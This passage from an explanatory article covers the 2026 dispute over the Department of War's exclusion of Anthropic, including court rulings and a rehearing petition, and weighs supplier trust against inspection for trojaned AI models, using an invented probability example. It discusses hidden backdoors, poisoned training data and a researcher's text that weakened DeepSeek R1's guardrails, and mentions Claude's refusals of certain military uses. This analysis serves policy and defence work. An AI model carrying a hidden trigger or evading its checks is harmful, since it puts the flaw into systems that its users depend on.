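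Henderson's reading keeps the legal term close to the meaning of a trojan, which is hidden by definition. The majority's reading extends the term to limits that a supplier openly declares. That makes some sense from the user's side, since a soldier whose model refuses a task is stuck whether or not the vendor gave warning. But a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another product.

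Neither side's main arguments depended on an inspection of Claude's weights. Lin found that the record did not explain, even at a high level, how the alleged backdoors would work or why the department's own tests would miss hidden biases. The record included a vendor's preliminary due-diligence report, but she found no evidence in it of the risks the department alleged. In summarizing its reasons, the appeals court cited Anthropic's account of its own training methods, Claude's past refusals and the contract dispute. Suppliers may conclude that describing their models candidly can help the government exclude them. The department could fairly reply that it asks for such descriptions to decide what to buy.

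On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent reports that they called the department's security rationale a pretext, because officials had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification. They also argued that a lawful process would have weighed the risks of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company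 that fell out of favour.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the designation under section 3252.

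### How much trust in the maker is worth

The technical argument for excluding suppliers is strongest when inspection is weak. Passing an inspection is no evidence against a trojan that nobody can detect, so the buyer has to rely more on trust in the model's maker.

Trust can matter more than inspection even when inspection works fairly well. Suppose that one model in ten from a hostile country has a trojan, compared with one in 1,000 from trusted suppliers, and that an inspection catches 80 percent of trojans and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of clean models (all invented figures). The chance that a model from the hostile country has a trojan after passing is

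(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

or about one in 40. The same calculation for the trusted suppliers gives about one in 4,500:

| Chance of a trojan | Before inspection | After passing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile country | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 40 |
| Trusted suppliers | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 4,500 |

An uninspected model from a trusted supplier is therefore safer than a model that has passed inspection but comes from the hostile country. The real difference in risk could be larger, because a hostile state has the money and expertise to build trojans that the inspection misses.

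But nobody knows the real figures, and a supplier's good intentions remove only part of the risk. A spy or a dishonest employee could plant a trojan at a loyal company, which is why Senators Gillibrand and Banks want AI contractors to report on insider threats. The company might also train its model on poisoned web pages, because American and Chinese developers use many of the same public sites. The text that weakened DeepSeek R1's safety guardrails came from a lone security researcher, not from the Chinese government.

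A model's origin is also weak evidence of whether a particular file is compromised. Someone may have altered an American model after its release, and a Chinese model could be clean. If the department excluded every model from a supplier, it would lose some good products, and the remaining suppliers could charge more.

Excluding a supplier can also fail to keep code written by its models out of military systems. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for national security systems. The law firm Wiley reported this in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A coding model with a trojan could therefore put a flaw into a military system even if the Department of War never bought the model.

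### Combining exclusion with inspection

In the invented example, the safest models come from trusted suppliers and have passed inspection. The department would need lineage records and signed hashes to confirm that a model came from the supplier it trusts.

The department could also exclude suppliers that refuse to let cleared evaluators examine their models, since it can observe a refusal but not a company's loyalty. A supplier that refused could still sell software for office work, but any supplier of targeting systems would have to give access, whatever its nationality. This would be fairer than judging whether a company can be trusted, though it would penalise companies that refuse for honest reasons, such as protecting their weights from theft.

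Because the department must consider less intrusive measures, it has a reason to try inspecting a supplier's models before excluding the supplier. In Anthropic's case, evaluators could have kept the approved version of Claude in service and compared each new version with it. That would have addressed the fear of a poisoned update more directly than a promise from the company, though not completely. It would not have settled the argument over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which was about who decides how the military uses a model.

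If evaluators found a trojan, the department would still have to decide what to do about the supplier. Excluding a company that planted the trojan would protect the department from that company's other products. A company that had unknowingly trained its model on poisoned data might only need to retrain it, and its competitors might have the same problem. Investigators would need the training records to tell which had happened.
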